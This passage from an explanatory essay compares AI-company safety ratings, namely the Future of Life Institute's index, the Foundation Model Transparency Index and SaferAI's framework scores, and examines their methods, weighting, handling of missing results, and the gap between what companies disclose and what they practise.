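Mistral told Axios that the method penalises open models. It releases its models' weights, the trained numbers that make a model work, and argues that customers can then add the safety controls they need. One indicator does count against releasing weights, because anyone who has them can also remove a model's safeguards, but this explains little of Mistral's result. Z.ai also releases the weights of its best models and came fifth, while xAI keeps its best models closed and came seventh. Mistral also had no safety framework or whistleblowing policy, both of which it could have published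 while still releasing its weights.

### What a grade means

A grade in the index is a panel's judgement of a company's documented practices, not a measure of product safety. The panel gave Anthropic a C+ after grading how it tests models, treats whistleblowers and deals with regulators. Krishan calls Anthropic "the safest AI company in the world, according to independent experts", but eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) is more accurate in stating that the scores do not certify how safely individual models perform in use.

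Findings can also become broader when others repeat them. The institute wrote that no company had run uplift studies on the specific models the institute selected. Krishan wrote that none of the nine companies runs such studies, but the grading sheets mention preliminary results from one such study in a report on an earlier Gemini model.

The grades also go out of date quickly. The winter edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), stopped collecting evidence on 8 November 2025 and missed four major models released soon afterwards. The summer edition rates Anthropic partly on Claude Opus 4.7, which the company has since replaced with stronger models. One reviewer criticised Anthropic for having "no independent audit", but in October, after that criticism, the company gave METR's staff access similar to an employee's. Reviewers for the next edition will have to decide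 how much weight to give that access.

A hospital choosing a chatbot would learn little from the difference between a C+ and a C. An investor or regulator who wants to know which companies publish their safety rules and accept outside testing would learn more, especially from the domain grades. Anthropic, for example, received a B for governance and a D+ for existential safety, which raise quite different questions for the company but can't be seen in its overall C+.

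## Ratings that count what companies disclose

The Future of Life Institute lets its reviewers decide how to weigh the evidence. Other ratings score companies against a published checklist, with a written rule for each item. Two examples are the Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and other universities, and SaferAI's ratings of safety policies. A reader who doubts a score can look up the item, read the evidence and apply the rule again.

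### One hundred yes-or-no questions

Foundation models, such as those behind ChatGPT, are large models that developers can adapt to many uses. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scores 13 companies on 100 indicators, each worth one point. Of these, 34 concern what goes into a model, such as training data and computing power, 30 concern the model itself, including tests of its risks, and 36 concern its use and the company's policies. A company gets the point if it discloses enough to meet the written definition, whatever the disclosure reveals, so a company that reports high water use scores the same as one that reports low use.

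The research team contacted 23 companies, and seven agreed to write a report covering every indicator. The team wrote reports on six others from public documents. Two team members then scored each company independently and agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 decisions. Two people answering at random, but saying yes about as often as the team did, would agree only 50 to 60% of the time.

Each company could then contest its scores. Companies clarified, corrected or added information on an average of 18.9 indicators, and the average score rose by 9.7 points. AI21 Labs gained 19 points. A company's score therefore depends partly on how much effort it puts into answering.

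The table gives the total and the share of points earned in three areas.

| Company | Total | Computing power | Risks | Mitigations | Who wrote the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 95 | 100% | 100% | 80% | Company |
| Writer | 72 | 100% | 40% | 40% | Company |
| AI21 Labs | 66 | 22% | 60% | 60% | Company |
| Anthropic | 46 | 0% | 60% | 80% | Researchers |
| Google | 41 | 11% | 20% | 40% | Company |
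| Amazon | 39 | 11% | 40% | 60% | Company |
| OpenAI | 35 | 0% | 60% | 80% | Company |
| DeepSeek | 32 | 44% | 20% | 20% | Researchers |
| Meta | 31 | 22% | 20% | 0% | Company |
| Alibaba | 26 | 11% | 0% | 0% | Researchers |
| Mistral | 18 | 0% | 0% | 20% | Researchers |
| Midjourney | 14 | 0% | 0% | 0% | Researchers |
| xAI | 14 | 11% | 0% | 0% | Researchers |

Wan and colleagues give Anthropic 43 and Meta 28 in one passage, but the published average of 40.69 matches the totals in the table, not the scores in that passage.

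Weighting every indicator equally has a large effect on the total scores. Writer, which sells AI to businesses, leads Anthropic by 26 points, although Anthropic discloses more about risks and mitigations. Nine indicators concern computing power, while only ten cover risks and mitigations combined. For judging safety, those ten are more useful than the total.

IBM also had less to lose by being open. It said its model cost about $10 million, so its methods are probably worth less to competitors than those behind the largest models. The Stanford centre that houses the index has partnerships with IBM and Google. The researchers disclose these partnerships and say they did not affect the scores, which readers can check against the companies' public reports.

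None of the 13 companies adequately discloses how much its training data overlaps with the tests, which is the most worrying result for anyone who rates models by their benchmark scores. Twelve publish capability results, but only IBM and AI21 Labs publish the code and prompts that others would need to reproduce them.

### The fall from 58 to 40

The index's average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40.69 in 2025. The 2025 average appears as 40 in the paper's abstract and as 41 on the index's website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Stanford HAI's AI Index 2026 lists the fall among its highlights, under the statement that AI companies "grew less transparent this year".

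The two averages come from different checklists. Of the 100 indicators in 2025, 55 were new, 36 were adapted from old ones and only nine stayed the same. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), the paper on the first edition, had said that later editions would adjust the indicators. Several became stricter. A company could once earn a point by saying that its model was capable of "text generation", but now it has to list the abilities it specifically trained the model for. Others became easier, such as those for which companies now have to disclose their five largest sources of data instead of all of them.

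The set of companies also changed, which accounts for most of the fall. Nine companies appear in both editions. Wan and colleagues give enough figures to calculate the change for eight of them, and Stanford CRFM reports that the ninth, AI21 Labs, fell by less than ten points. These figures imply that the nine companies' average fell by only five or six points. The other eleven or twelve points came from replacing five companies that had averaged more than 60 with four newcomers (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) that averaged 21.5.

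Even the smaller fall partly reflects the new questions and weaker cooperation. In 2024 every company wrote its own report. In 2025 seven companies did, and they averaged 54, while the six whose reports were written by the researchers averaged 25. Secretive companies are probably less willing to write a report, but some information is also hard for outsiders to find. The team also used an AI agent to search for information on these six companies. On average, it found more than the human searchers on 13 indicators per company and less on eight. A company can therefore score zero on an indicator because nobody found the right document.

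Some companies did become more secretive. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its supplier of computing power in 2024 but named no supplier in 2025, and AI21 Labs stopped disclosing the size of its training data. But these examples don't show how large the overall decline was. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* mentions the change in criteria, which the highlight in the AI Index leaves out. The researchers could measure the decline by rescoring the 2024 reports on the new indicators.

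### SaferAI's ratings of safety frameworks

A safety framework is a company's policy for finding and managing catastrophic risks from its models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) gives SaferAI's ratings of 12 such policies. The ratings use 65 criteria, based largely on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover risk identification, risk analysis, risk treatment and governance.

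Each criterion gets 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%. A score of 25% means the framework partly addresses the criterion with limited information, and 75% means it addresses the criterion well and in substantial detail. Vague promises such as "we may consider" score lower than firm ones. SaferAI then takes a weighted average in which each area counts for a quarter.

An earlier set of SaferAI's scores, in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025), shows how the weights work. Coverage of known risks makes up half of a group of criteria, and that group makes up 40% of its area:

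weight in the total = 0.25 × 0.40 × 0.50 = 5%

Anthropic scored 50% on this criterion, which added 2.5 points to its total. A company's own method for finding unknown risks had a weight of only about 2.5%. A reader who thinks unknown risks matter more can change that weight and recalculate, but can't do so with a panel's confidential grades.

In the latest ratings, Anthropic leads with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%, the Emirati company G42 with 24%, Meta with 21% and Google DeepMind with 20%. The median is 18%, and Cohere is last with 8%. Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI helped write G42's framework.

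These low scores reflect an intentionally demanding standard. Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a company would score 54% if it copied the best existing answer to each criterion. On governance, it would score 75%, compared with a median of 20%, so most companies could improve a great deal by copying what others have already published.

SaferAI's scale leaves more to judgement than a yes-or-no question. If a scorer raised OpenAI from 25% to 50% on one criterion with a weight of 5%, OpenAI's total would rise by 1.25 points and overtake Anthropic's. Stelling and colleagues had two other researchers review the scores and published more than 100,000 words of reasons and suggestions, so readers can at least see where they disagree with the scoring.

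Anthropic's score is also out of date because it is based on version 2.2 of the company's policy. The company released a substantially changed version on 24 February 2026, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

### OpenAI in both ratings

Of the six companies that appear in both ratings, Anthropic ranks first and xAI last in each. But OpenAI ranks fourth for transparency, 11 points behind Anthropic, and second for its safety framework, one point behind.

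The difference comes from what each list covers. OpenAI and Anthropic have identical scores on the Transparency Index's indicators for risks and model mitigations. OpenAI loses its 11 points elsewhere, mainly on the sources of its training data, access to its models, usage statistics and rules for users. SaferAI's criteria cover almost none of these subjects, so OpenAI's framework can score nearly as well as Anthropic's there even though the company discloses less about its business as a whole, a difference that averaging the two scores would hide.

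### What to do with a blank

Both checklists can score a missing disclosure as zero because disclosure is part of what they measure. Missing results are a harder problem for raters who want to know how safe a model is. Stanford HAI's chapter on responsible AI has a table of the benchmark results that developers reported for seven leading models. It includes 36 of 63 possible results for nine capability benchmarks, but only five of 63 for nine benchmarks of safety and related qualities.

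A test result may be missing for several reasons. Stanford HAI points out that companies run their own safety tests but rarely publish them in a common form, and that a fairness test designed for hiring may not suit a hospital. A company may also have run the test and withheld the result because it was unfavorable. Outside testers fill few of these gaps because the best-known ones focus on capability.

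When a score is missing, a rater can average the remaining scores, count the missing one as zero, or estimate it. In the invented example below, the estimates in the last column replace each missing score with the average of the other models' scores on that test, which is 77 for test 2 and 74 for test 3.

| Invented model | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Blanks ignored | Blanks as zero | Blanks estimated |
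|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 92 | – | – | 92 | 31 | 81 |
| B | 70 | 72 | 74 | 72 | 72 | 72 |
| C | 90 | 82 | – | 86 | 57 | 82 |

Model A comes first if the rater ignores blanks, B if blanks count as zero, and C if the rater estimates them.

Ignoring missing results rewards a company for publishing only its best result. Counting them as zero removes that incentive, but a company that skipped an unsuitable test would then look as dangerous as one that failed it completely.

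Estimating assumes that the missing scores resemble the published ones, so it may be less fair than it seems. If A's developer had hidden two scores of 50, A's true average would be 64, which would put it last. A more careful rater could predict each missing score from the model's other results. This works fairly well for capability, where benchmark scores tend to be correlated, but much less well for safety, where they often aren't.

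Safety raters usually do best to leave missing scores blank and give a range for the average. Model A's average could be from 31 to 97, and C's from 57 to 91, so a rater cannot tell from the published results which of the three models is safest. The rater can still compare the models on test 1, which has scores for all three, and can run the missing tests if the models are available.

### Publication and practice

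The main objection to checklists is that they reward companies for what they publish rather than what they do. Stelling and colleagues accept that a careful company with sparse documents may score below a careless one with detailed promises. They also check only whether a framework describes a process, not whether the process is good, so a company could earn credit for setting a danger threshold so high that no model would reach it in time.

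xAI's record shows how little a promise can mean. In July 2025, in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), xAI had the highest score of five companies, 57%, for setting out how much risk it would accept. The company had published only a draft framework by then. It released Grok 4 that month without a system card, although it had committed to sharing test results, and the final framework in August dropped specific capability thresholds that had been in the draft. In SaferAI's latest ratings, no company reaches 25% for defining the risk it would accept.

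In 2025 Wan and colleagues gave companies sample answers, and almost every IBM answer copied the format. IBM's score rose by 31 points that year. Its answers contain real information, such as a breakdown of costs, but a less scrupulous company could copy the format while disclosing much less.

The usual defense of rating disclosure is that outsiders can verify it. They can't give credit for a safeguard that is kept secret, and the company could abandon it without their noticing. Other assessments, including the Future of Life Institute's grades, also depend on what companies publish, and people who compile benchmark scores need to know how each developer ran its tests.

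Checklists can also lead companies to disclose new information. The average score on the same indicators rose from 37 to 58 between 2023 and 2024, and Stanford CRFM reports that in 2024 companies disclosed previously unpublished information on an average of 16.6 indicators. In 2025, eight of the 13 companies described how they protect their models from theft, some for the first time in response to the index.

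This is a strong argument for publishing checklist scores, but not for treating them as safety grades. Outsiders can confirm that a company published a claim without being able to tell whether it is true. METR's review of Anthropic also showed that evidence withheld from the public can change an assessment.

New laws will also make some of the points easier to earn. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* notes that California, New York and the European Union have begun to require safety frameworks, so raters will soon learn little about a company from the mere fact that it has one. California can also fine a company up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, which gives companies a reason to keep their promises but also to make them vague. SaferAI discourages vague language by giving it lower scores, but those scores probably influence companies less than a fine would.

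Raters will usually learn more from individual indicators than from the total. For example, if a developer does not disclose how much its training data overlaps with a benchmark, a rater has a specific reason to give less weight to the developer's reported score on that benchmark.
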